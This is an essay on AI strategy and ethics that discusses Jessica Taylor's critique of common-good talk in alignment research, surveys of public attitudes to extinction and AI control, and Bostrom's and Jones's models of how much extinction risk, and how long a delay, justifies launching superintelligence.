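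Boundaries offer a better answer to the nationalist because they limit what people may do for their own side without telling them to care about everyone equally. A father may pay for his daughter's education instead of a stranger's, but he may not steal the stranger's savings to do it. Similarly, a government may spend its taxes on its own citizens, but the potential gain to its 330 million citizens does not justify launching an AI with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone on Earth. In expectation, that launch would kill about 380 million foreigners, more than the country's population. By the same rule, humans may decline to create successor AIs, but if they create AIs that can suffer, they may not torture them.

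If anti-realism is true, a nationalist who rejects these limits isn't making a factual mistake. But he is inconsistent if he complains when a stronger country endangers his own people. If he is willing to accept that treatment, or expects always to be the strongest, others can't refute him and may have to stop him. Groups also have practical reasons to respect one another's boundaries, even if they don't share an ethical view.

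Boundaries depend on some view of who owns what, and humans currently own all property. A newly created AI would own nothing, and a rule against taking other people's property would keep it that way. Carlsmith admits that these questions are difficult even among humans, who still argue about taxation and whether wild animals have a right to their territory. Boundaries also don't determine who should have the distant galaxies, because nobody owns them yet. A strategist can work openly for her own descendants to settle those galaxies, but she can't accuse a rival of wrongdoing merely for wanting the same for his.

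## Does talk of the common good hide what people want?

People who work on AI risk often say they do it for humanity, and seldom say they do it for their own descendants. In *Selfishness, preference falsification, and AI alignment* (2021), the former alignment researcher Jessica Taylor argues that such talk often hides what people want, and that researchers who lose touch with their own wants do worse research. Her argument doesn't show that the common good is a bad standard, because an ethical justification can be sound even if the person offering it is insincere. But a strategy starts from what the strategists want, so if they are wrong about that, their plan may serve nobody.

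### Where human values are found

Taylor imagines aliens trying to work out what humans value. They could study individuals, collective products such as legal codes and internet protocols, or the values that any working mind needs, such as logical consistency. She thinks they would learn most from individuals. An internet protocol may require one computer to acknowledge another's request to connect, which lets people communicate but reveals very little about what they want to say. Institutions can leave out most of what their members care about, because the members will pursue those things anyway. The values that every mind needs are even less informative, since an AI that wanted only paperclips would share them.

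It may still be hard to tell what an individual wants. AI researchers usually represent a person's values as preferences between outcomes, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that this misses much of the content of those values. For instance, a woman who wants to be a good friend has an idea of what friendship involves, and a ranking of outcomes would leave that idea out.

### When the common good refers only to itself

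Taylor thinks the phrase "the common good" loses its content especially easily. If everyone tries to serve the common good, and takes it to be roughly the average of what people say they want, then everyone will say they want the common good. The average will then reflect only people's support for the average, and may have little to do with what anyone originally wanted.

A simple model shows how far people would have to defer to one another for this to happen. The members of a movement vote each year on what share of its budget should go to AI safety. Each privately wants *w*, but gives a weight of λ to last year's average, *C*, and so votes for

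(1 − λ)*w* + λ*C*.

Let *w* be 20 per cent and last year's average 60 per cent. If λ is 0.9, the average falls to 56 per cent after one year, 34 per cent after ten, and eventually 20 per cent. If λ is 1, it stays at 60 per cent forever, whatever the members want. So the common good becomes entirely self-referential only if everyone defers completely. But strong deference can keep it far from what people want for a long time. For example, if λ is 0.99, the average takes 69 years to fall halfway, to 40 per cent.

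The model also suggests a danger that Taylor doesn't discuss. When most people stop saying what they want, the few who still do can decide what "the common good" means. For example, if one member votes for 90 per cent every year while everyone else copies the last average, the average gradually moves towards 90.

### Paying to harm others

Taylor also expects groups to have values that are harder to reconcile than those of individuals. In her example, 100 people compete, and each can spend 1 unit of energy to destroy 10 units of someone else's. If everyone starts with 100 units, an attacker ends up with less energy and a smaller share of the total, 0.991 per cent instead of 1 per cent. But if the same people form two teams of 50, an attack leaves the attacker's team with 4,999 units and the other with 4,990. The attacking team's share rises from 50 to 50.05 per cent, and Taylor says the common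 word for this situation is "war".

However, the number of rivals matters more in this example than whether they are individuals or groups. With these numbers, an attack increases the attacker's share whenever the attacker holds more than one-eleventh of the total. One of ten equal individuals would therefore increase her share by attacking, but one of twenty equal teams would not. The attack also appeals only to someone who cares more about her share than about how much she has. A commenter pointed to evidence that individuals also harm each other out of spite. The example therefore gives more reason to worry about a contest between a few AI companies or countries than about collective values in general.

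### Preference falsification

The social scientist Timur Kuran introduced the term "preference falsification" in 1987 and developed it in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification* quotes his definition, in which a private preference is what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures" and a public preference is what they convey to others. People falsify their preferences when they choose to convey a different preference from their private one. This can make an unpopular policy look popular. Nine out of ten engineers at a company might want to postpone a launch, yet all applaud the date because everyone else is applauding.

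Taylor thinks people also hide their wants from themselves. Her examples are people who say they don't mind which restaurant they go to, people who never feel motivated to do what they say they want to do, and schools that train children to say what pleases the teacher. These examples are weak evidence, since someone who says she doesn't mind where she eats may be telling the truth. Taylor also cites two estimates that most adults behave this way, but they are only the impressions of a podcast guest and a blogger.

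She also quotes the writer Michelle Reilly, who presumes that people are lying, mistaken or under cultural pressure if they claim values that wouldn't have spread their genes in the ancestral environment. This goes too far. Evolution gave people desires that tended to spread their genes, which is different from giving them a desire to spread their genes. A couple who love their adopted child, for example, aren't lying or confused about what they want.

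### From ordinary wanting to detached research

Taylor describes how someone could end up doing alignment research that has nothing to do with their own wants:

1. People want many things, but they learn to emphasise the wants that are long-term and serve the common good.
2. This leads them to think about AI, because automation matters so much in the long run.
3. They move on to alignment, because the long-term future depends on it.
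4. They understand little about alignment, so they copy other people's idea of what good research looks like.

The purpose of aligned AI, which Taylor calls "friendly AI", is to bring about what people want. She argues that the phrase means nothing to researchers who have lost sight of what they themselves want. If everyone in an institution had to pursue a goal designed by a committee, they would be working for something nobody wanted, much like a paperclip maximiser. Making "build friendly AI" the official goal wouldn't help unless somebody involved wanted a particular result. Taylor says her own research went wrong in this way, because she was trying not to be bad, or not to look bad, and was only pretending to try to solve the problem.

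But many people do excellent work towards goals they don't share. An engineer can design a safe bridge purely for the salary, because inspectors will notice if it is unsafe. Alignment researchers have no equally reliable test of whether a superintelligence would be safe, so a project could look successful for years and achieve nothing. Someone who wants her children to survive has a stronger reason to notice this than someone who mainly wants her colleagues' approval. Taylor's argument is therefore most convincing for work whose results are hard to check, and much less convincing for a task such as building a test that detects whether a model resists being switched off.

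### Rules instead of a shared goal

Taylor concludes that people should pursue their own ends, including selfish ones, under rules that allow others to do the same. Chess players, for example, want to win, but they also want the game to have rules. She compares this approach to Kant's categorical imperative and to mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with finding rules under which people with different aims produce a good result. She prefers such rules to utilitarianism, which she thinks may pressure everyone to claim to serve the common good and hide what else they want. People in an organisation that demands altruism will mostly learn to fake it, because altruism is so hard to verify.

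One commenter objected that no rules can satisfy everyone if people want to outrank each other. Taylor agreed that some people have to lose, but thought they could still enjoy a contest they might have won. Her proposal also leaves open how groups with different aims would agree on the rules, which is a bargaining problem.

She may be too harsh on committees. Imagine ten people who each want ten things, six of which they all want, such as staying alive. An AI that followed a committee's list of shared wants would satisfy 60 of the 100 wants. An AI that followed the private list of its founder, one of the ten, would also satisfy his other four, for a total of 64. But if one of those four is to rule over the others, and this deprives each of the other nine of a shared want, such as a say in how they are governed, the total falls to 55. The best arrangement would secure the six shared wants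 and leave everyone free to pursue the rest, which is close to what Taylor recommends. But people would need something like a committee to agree on the shared list.

### Sincere altruism and feigned selfishness

Taylor is probably right that people who claim to care only about the common good are leaving something out, but their altruism can still be real. A donor who anonymously gives away a tenth of her income gains no reputation from it, and she can care about strangers while spending the rest on herself. A very small concern for each of the world's people can be enough to justify a career in AI safety, so a researcher can be mostly selfish and still sincerely want to help everyone.

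People can also fake selfishness. In a group that admires toughness, someone who cares about strangers may claim to be motivated by money. Taylor recognises that some people try to look bad, which she calls "vice signaling". Pressure can also keep people from voicing concern for others. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which 82 per cent of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns for fear of damaging their reputations. If that is typical, hidden concern for safety may be a bigger problem at AI companies than fake altruism.

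### How bad people think extinction would be

Surveys offer some evidence of what people want when their colleagues aren't listening. In an early experiment, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked these people whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or between the last two. Someone who thinks mainly of the victims should choose the first, which involves four times as many deaths, while someone who thinks mainly of humanity's lost future should choose the second.

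Other participants saw versions in which the victims were zebras, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them, there was a reminder that only extinction would end humanity's future, or the text said that humanity would have a very long and happy future if it survived. The table gives the percentage who thought the second difference was greater.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to existential risk |
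|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder about the future | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Long and happy future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American one 855 and the student one 196. The American results repeated the British pattern, except that the effect of the sterility version was no longer statistically significant.

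A short reminder doubled the share of people who put the lost future first. Preference falsification can't easily explain this, because nobody was pressing the participants to hide anything. They may not have thought about the long term until the reminder mentioned it, though they may also have guessed from it which answer the researchers expected.

A person can also care a great deal about the future and still choose the first difference in the basic question. With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 6.4 billion deaths, and the second is 1.6 billion deaths plus the lost future. She should choose the second only if she considers the lost future worse than 4.8 billion deaths. Someone who thought it as bad as four billion deaths would choose the first. So the experiment doesn't show that most people care only about those now alive.

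Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked related questions in the United States and China but did not repeat this comparison. In each of three samples, between 66 and 70 per cent of people thought that extinction within a century would be bad, and 7 to 9 per cent thought it would be good. Participants' strongest reasons for thinking it bad came from more than one standpoint: the loss of human progress, the duty to protect future generations and the pain of the dying.

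In one American sample, 63 per cent agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. But when another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. People readily endorse a noble aim when they give up nothing by agreeing. The second sample also disagreed strongly about where extinction belonged. Its rankings had a standard deviation of 2.7 places, compared with 2.3 if people had ranked it at random, so many must have put it near the top and many near the bottom.

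### What people in the field want

There is much less evidence about people who work on AI risk. Schubert and colleagues recruited their last group through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, and kept the 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause and passed an attention check. The 86 per cent in the table is 24 people out of 28, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 94 per cent. The participants weren't necessarily AI safety researchers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) surveyed AI researchers in general, but it asked about machine consciousness.

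Even a larger sample would leave the motive unclear. People who count everyone's welfare impartially and people who love humanity and want it to continue would both say that extinction is uniquely bad. The respondents' movement also expects them to say so, though they probably feel less pressure when answering a questionnaire than they would in a meeting.

A list experiment could test for preference falsification. Half the participants see four harmless statements and say how many are true of them, without saying which. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I would put my family's survival ahead of the long-term future". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.6, about 60 per cent of people accept the sensitive statement, although nobody has had to admit it. This method needs a large sample. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, estimating the share to within ten percentage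 points takes about 1,500 people.

### Who the public wants in control

Most Americans want humans to keep control of AI. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) is among the stronger polls because its 2,140 adults came from a randomly selected panel. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, the Associated Press reported (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters, in which 58 per cent opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61 per cent thought humans would have little or no control over it.

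Voters' answers depend heavily on the alternatives they are offered. In the poll for AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 82 per cent of 1,007 likely voters agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. When they chose between a temporary ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, they preferred the ban by 63 to 17 per cent. But when the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21 per cent chose the ban and 66 per cent chose the standards.

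Human control also leaves open which humans should have it. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-five per cent said the replacement of human decision-making was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, and the same share said this about power becoming concentrated among its builders. Respondents would rather have international scientific organisations or national regulators decide than technology companies.

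Loss of control isn't most people's main worry about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival, but Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* found that voters who had to choose between economic disruption and AI escaping human control tended to worry more about economic disruption.

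Some people would also welcome more AI control. In a poll described by Beliefnet, 41 per cent of 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39 supported letting an advanced AI control most public policy decisions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that the idea of letting AIs succeed humanity has gradually gained support, though it doesn't say how many people support it.

These polls don't show which standpoint people take. A voter may want humans in control because she fears for her job, her children's lives or the future of the species. A pollster could separate these motives with the cleaner version of Barnett's thought experiment, in which people now alive fare equally well whoever comes after them.

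## How much AI risk should people alive today accept?

About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. From the standpoint of impartial welfare, delaying advanced AI by ten years would lose almost nothing, because the future could last a billion years. The loss would be far greater for people now alive, since many of them would die during the delay and a superintelligence might have saved them. In a 2026 working paper, Bostrom tries to calculate how much extinction risk would be worth accepting to avoid those deaths.

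Some writers compare launching superintelligence to Russian roulette, but Bostrom prefers the comparison to risky surgery. Someone who refuses to play roulette stays healthy, but a patient with severe heart disease who refuses an operation will die of the disease. Whether and when she should have the operation depends on how dangerous it is, how quickly surgeons are improving and how long she can expect to live without it.

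### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people now alive have about 40 years left on average, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is just over 30. After a successful launch, he assumes, new medicine would hold everyone's annual risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy as long as

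(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which gives *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

A more general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀).

Here *m*₀ is the annual death rate without superintelligence (1/40), and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The terms *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after that launch.

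At a 97 per cent risk, launching superintelligence only just breaks even. People would have an average of 42 years left instead of 40, but they would very probably die on launch day. The threshold also depends heavily on what superintelligence would do for people and how they value it. Bostrom gives the first three figures below, and the other three follow from the formulas in his appendices.

| What a successful launch brings | Highest acceptable risk |
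|---|---|
| 1,400 years of life | 97% |
| 60 years of life | 33% |
| 60 years, each twice as good as now | 67% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| 1,400 years, discounted, each twice as good | 72% |
| 1,400 years, discounted, each twice as good, with risk aversion | 61% |

At a 3 per cent discount rate, 1,400 more years of life are worth only about 33 years now, and 40 more years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much, so the acceptable risk falls by more than half.

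Risk aversion matters because few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. Bostrom uses a typical figure from health economics, which implies that a person would want about a 60 per cent chance of success before accepting that gamble. But nobody has faced a real choice about living for a thousand years, so applying such figures to superintelligence is a large extrapolation.

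All of these thresholds depend on the assumption that a failed launch would kill everyone immediately. Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, which would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable. One commenter on his paper suggested that a few powerful people might instead control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the 97 per cent threshold would fall to 49 per cent.

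### How long to wait

People could also launch later, after more safety research. In Bostrom's timing model, research removes a fixed share *g* of the remaining catastrophe probability each year. A risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year is 18 per cent after one year and 16.2 per cent after two. If the initial risk is *p*₀, the delay that maximises life expectancy is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)], where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).

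If this gives zero or less, people should launch at once. The formula amounts to launching when the catastrophe probability has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). Until then, another year of safety research lowers the chance of dying at launch by more than the chance of dying during that year.

Oddly, the rule allows a more dangerous launch when research progresses slowly, because waiting then does little to make the launch safer. If research removes half the risk each year, people should wait until the risk is down to 3.4 per cent. If it removes a tenth each year, they should launch at 19 per cent, and if it removes a hundredth, at 69 per cent.

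The table shows Bostrom's best delays before he adds discounting, a better quality of life or risk aversion.

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
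| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31. A commenter who rebuilt the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate or slow pace. A year or two is enough if research reduces the risk very quickly, and waiting achieves nothing if research doesn't reduce it at all.

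Bostrom then adds the complications one at a time. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, they change the best delay as follows.

| Model | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| With life also twice as good after launch | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
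| With risk aversion as well | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favours waiting because the danger of a launch is immediate, while most of the benefit of a successful one lies centuries away. But it can favour launching sooner if life afterwards would be much better, because an impatient person wants that better life to start soon. For example, if life after launch would be twice as good and the initial risk is 50 per cent, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 per cent shortens the best delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years.

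These adjustments matter a great deal when safety research is slow. Suppose the initial risk is 50 per cent and research removes 1 per cent of it a year. In the simplest model, it is best to launch at once. With a 3 per cent discount rate, the best wait is 29 years. Adding a better quality of life brings the wait back to zero, and adding risk aversion then raises it to 4.4 years. The model is therefore little help in deciding when to launch for someone who thinks the field is making little progress on alignment.

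The remaining risk at launch is also high. In the fullest version in the table, a person who starts with a 50 per cent risk waits 8.4 years and then accepts a 21 per cent chance that everyone dies.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, followed by diminishing returns. Before then, researchers have to study weaker systems and hope that the lessons carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it under controlled conditions and perhaps use it to speed up their own work.

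In his scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI becomes available and 25 per cent a year for the next twelve months. A 50 per cent risk would fall to 35 per cent in under four months and to 26 per cent after 1.3 years. The rate then drops to 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years and 2 per cent after that. The first year or so of a pause therefore reduces risk far more than later years, and in many cases it is best to end the pause at that point. The table shows the best length of pause once AGI is available, assuming 5 per cent annual progress beforehand. The initial risk is the chance of catastrophe if people could launch AGI today.

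| AGI becomes available | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| In 5 years | 3.6 months | 9 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| In 10 years | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The mathematician Haggstrom reports in *Full speed ahead!* that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, expected AI equal to "a country of geniuses" perhaps as soon as late 2026, or a few years later. Prominent forecasts from late 2026 also put AI of this kind only a few years away, so the first two rows are the most relevant. The suggested pause in those rows is about a year for anyone who puts the risk between 20 and 50 per cent.

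Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before deploying it widely. If AGI would otherwise take five years and the initial risk is 20 per cent, the best plan in his model is to build it immediately and pause for 1.3 years. AGI then launches 3.7 years earlier than it would if developers neither hurried nor paused. If the initial risk is 80 per cent, the best plan is to take the full five years and then pause for another 2.2.

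The advice to hurry is only good if developers can pause when they arrive. Otherwise, they have given up years of research for nothing. The leading company could pause by using its lead for safety work, an option Bostrom likes because it needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he says the leading companies are only months apart. That might allow the 3.6-month pause in the table but not the 1.3-year one, unless rivals or governments agreed to wait too.

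Changes in the ordinary death rate would also affect how long to pause. Systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or provoke a war, and that danger is a reason for a shorter pause. An effective treatment for ageing would be a reason for a longer one. Bostrom suggests that if we became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer launch, because most people could expect to live that long. One commenter complained that he never estimates how likely this is, although he models safety progress in great detail. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but that it has been slow so far.

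Developers can also learn how dangerous a system is while they wait. Bostrom models this by giving the system seven possible levels of risk, from 1 to 99 per cent, all equally likely, with an average of 50 per cent. The system fails each safety test with a probability equal to its current risk. If it took one test at the start, passing would lower the average to about 20 per cent and failing would raise it to about 80. Developers should therefore decide in advance how they will respond to results instead of fixing a launch date. In one of his scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and makes the launch slightly safer. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years at slightly greater risk. Testing is of no use if a company would launch even after a failed test.

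### What a ten-year pause would cost

A discussion under Barnett's 2025 essay on delaying AI contains a simpler calculation, in which a ten-year pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. During those ten years about 680 million people would die, or 8.3 per cent of everyone now alive. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would save 1 per cent of people on average, or about 82 million. If superintelligence would have prevented all the deaths during those ten years, the pause loses about eight times as many lives as it saves.

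A ten-year pause would have to lower the risk by about 8.3 percentage points to break even, or about 0.8 points for each year of delay. If the risk starts at 2 per cent, even a ten-year pause that makes AI perfectly safe isn't worthwhile. A ten-year pause that cuts the risk from 30 to 20 per cent is.

The answer is different for a young person. A 25-year-old man with a 4.3 per cent chance of dying by the age of 45 runs an average risk of about 0.2 percentage points a year. A year's delay therefore improves his own chance of survival if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than that. A ten-year pause that cut the risk from 5 to 2 per cent would be good for him, although across the whole population it would still lead to more deaths than it prevented.

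Both calculations assume that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it launched. If it could prevent only half of them, the break-even points would halve, to about 0.4 and 0.1 points a year. A lag between launch and cures makes less difference than it might seem, because even if the cures took ten years to develop, a ten-year pause would still delay them by ten years. But people who died before the cures arrived would share the danger of an early launch and gain nothing from it.

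The astronomical waste argument counts all future lives. If the future could last a billion years, a ten-year delay is worthwhile on this view if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. For the delay to be worthwhile for people now alive, the reduction has to be about eight million times larger. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore disagree about a pause solely because they differ on whose lives to count.

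Bostrom's timing tables make the harm from a short delay look about three times too high. That harm depends on how many people die soon. He turns an average of 40 remaining years into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, but only about 0.8 per cent of people now alive will die in the next year, since most are young enough to have decades left.

Correcting this can change the answer a lot. With a 20 per cent initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom's simplest model gives a best delay of 8 months. A death rate of 1 per cent, which allows for people now alive growing older during the wait, raises the delay to 8.6 years and lowers the risk at which people should launch from 19 per cent to 8. The change is smaller in the version with a 3 per cent discount rate and a life twice as good after launch, where the best choice moves from launching at once to waiting about a year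 and a half. So even for people now alive, the case for hurrying is weaker than the tables suggest.

### The old, the sick and the poor

An average also hides conflicts between people. Suppose again that the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year. An 80-year-old with a 6 per cent chance of dying each year maximises her life expectancy by launching at once. For the 25-year-old, the same formula gives a delay of about 25 years if his annual risk of dying stays constant, and somewhat less if it rises with age. Illness has the same effect as old age, so a 30-year-old with an incurable cancer has as much reason to hurry as an 80-year-old.

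People whose lives are going badly also have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom doesn't think the younger populations of poor countries cancel this out. Young people can wait longer, but people in rich countries still have more years left on average. He concludes that a planner who gives extra weight to the worst off should choose an earlier launch than one who counts everyone's years equally.

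This assumes that the worst off would get the treatments. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by about four hours. If one person in ten did, the average would rise from 40 to 176 years, and Bostrom's first formula would allow a 77 per cent risk. But the other nine in ten would run that risk without benefiting. Poor people have reason to want an early launch only if someone has credibly promised to share the benefits with them, and Bostrom's paper leaves out such questions.

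Not everyone wants to live for centuries. Bostrom describes a "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Early launch then looks much worse, because it endangers young people, who haven't yet had their 70 years, for the sake of extra life that has little value. A person who wanted no extra years, but expected life after launch to be twice as good, would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent if the choice were between launching now and never launching.

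Bostrom suspects that this view reflects what old age is like today, with its pain, loneliness and failing health. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, but weaker evidence on whether a healthy person would want to live to 1,000.

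These differences also affect who should decide. Bostrom notes that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to postpone the launch. A commenter went further and argued that Bostrom's model could never lead to a launch, because people who reran it each year would keep getting the same answer. That is wrong as long as safety research continues, since the research brings the risk closer to the threshold every year. But each new generation of young people would set a lower threshold than the ageing people it replaced, and so would wait longer than those older people wanted.

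### If AI brings wealth but not longer lives

In Bostrom's models, the extra centuries of life account for most of the acceptable risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones studies whether to develop AI at all, comparing the risk of extinction with faster economic growth. His later work on safety spending takes the development of AI as given.

In Jones's simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an American who consumes about $40,000 a year, or roughly six times as much. Under the model, people should use AI as long as this ratio is lower than the growth rate divided by the annual risk. Here that figure is 10, so they should start. As people get richer, the value of a year of life rises relative to their consumption,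 and they should stop when the ratio eventually reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number, γ. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same amount to her wellbeing however rich she already is. When γ is 2 or more, no amount of consumption can raise her wellbeing above a fixed limit.

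| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, growth divided by risk is only 5, and people should not use the AI at all, whatever the value of γ. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration, and the 33 per cent in the table depends on the lower figure.

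When γ is 2, even infinite wealth would raise an average American's wellbeing by only a sixth. She should therefore refuse any single gamble for infinite wealth that carries more than a 14 per cent chance of death. If she valued every year of life equally, doubling her remaining lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent. Jones finds that large risks become tolerable if AI reduces mortality, because people would then be risking years of life to gain more years.

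His model also supports Bostrom's claim about the poor. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 times her annual consumption, compared with 6 times for the average American. For 10 per cent growth, she would accept an annual extinction risk of up to 4 per cent, and the average American only 1.7 per cent. A policy that suits a rich country could therefore look overcautious to people in a poor one, if they shared in the growth.

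### What life-years leave out

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Bostrom's paper that people want more than a long and pleasant life. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand. He thinks the surgery comparison fails because it leaves the patient's wishes out of the decision.

Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. He said he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He added that concern for children favours a later launch and concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He didn't address the wish that the world should not end, leaving it for a separate analysis that would count future generations.

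The cancelling applies only to concern for people who are already alive. It doesn't offset the wish that humanity should continue, and even a fairly weak wish of this kind can change the answer. One commenter considered an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, and supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. They could then wait 11 years instead of 8 months, which would reduce the risk at launch from 19 to 6 per cent and still leave them a life expectancy of about 1,000 years.

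The commenter's method gives the longest delay people could accept, which may be longer than the one they would choose. But the best delay, calculated directly, also gets longer. In Bostrom's simplest model, it rises from 8 months to about 1.4 years if a person values humanity's survival as much as 140 extra years of her own life, and to about 7 years if she values it as much as 1,400 extra years.

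Habryka was harsher, comparing the person-affecting view to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone who stood between him and his goal. He said that earlier generations who thought this way would have staked humanity's survival on tiny chances of immortality. That claim overstates what the model implies. A launch raises life expectancy only if it has at least a 3 per cent chance of success, and no medieval alchemist could reasonably have expected such good odds.

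Bostrom replied that governments take an even narrower view than his, since they care little about foreigners or about people who might live thousands of years from now. Habryka answered that any politician would consider worldwide infertility a disaster, even if everyone now alive had a happy life. Neither this example nor *Children of Men* shows how much of their own lives people would give up to prevent extinction.

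Another commenter objected to the 97 per cent threshold by imagining a launch that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and lets the survivors live for 1,400 years. In a footnote, Bostrom says the catastrophe probability can also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. His first formula therefore gives this launch the same score as one with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, since the survivors could rebuild.

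Bostrom answered that the formula shows only when a launch raises average life expectancy, not when it is acceptable, and that his later models take more into account. He also thought that killing a random part of the population might differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results were the same. Many people would accept that distinction as a defense of a government that declines to ban AI, but it is a much weaker defense of the company that launches the system, because the company would itself be doing the killing.

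### Consent and the step to policy

Haggstrom complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which a surgeon needs from a patient. He accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban, but thinks a launch should at least have the agreement of a solid majority. He expects that most people would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years.

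Haggstrom also points out that immediate launch is sometimes the best choice in Bostrom's model despite a 95 per cent risk, but this happens only when safety research makes no progress and people don't discount the future. With a 3 per cent discount rate and no progress, the best choice at that level of risk is never to launch.

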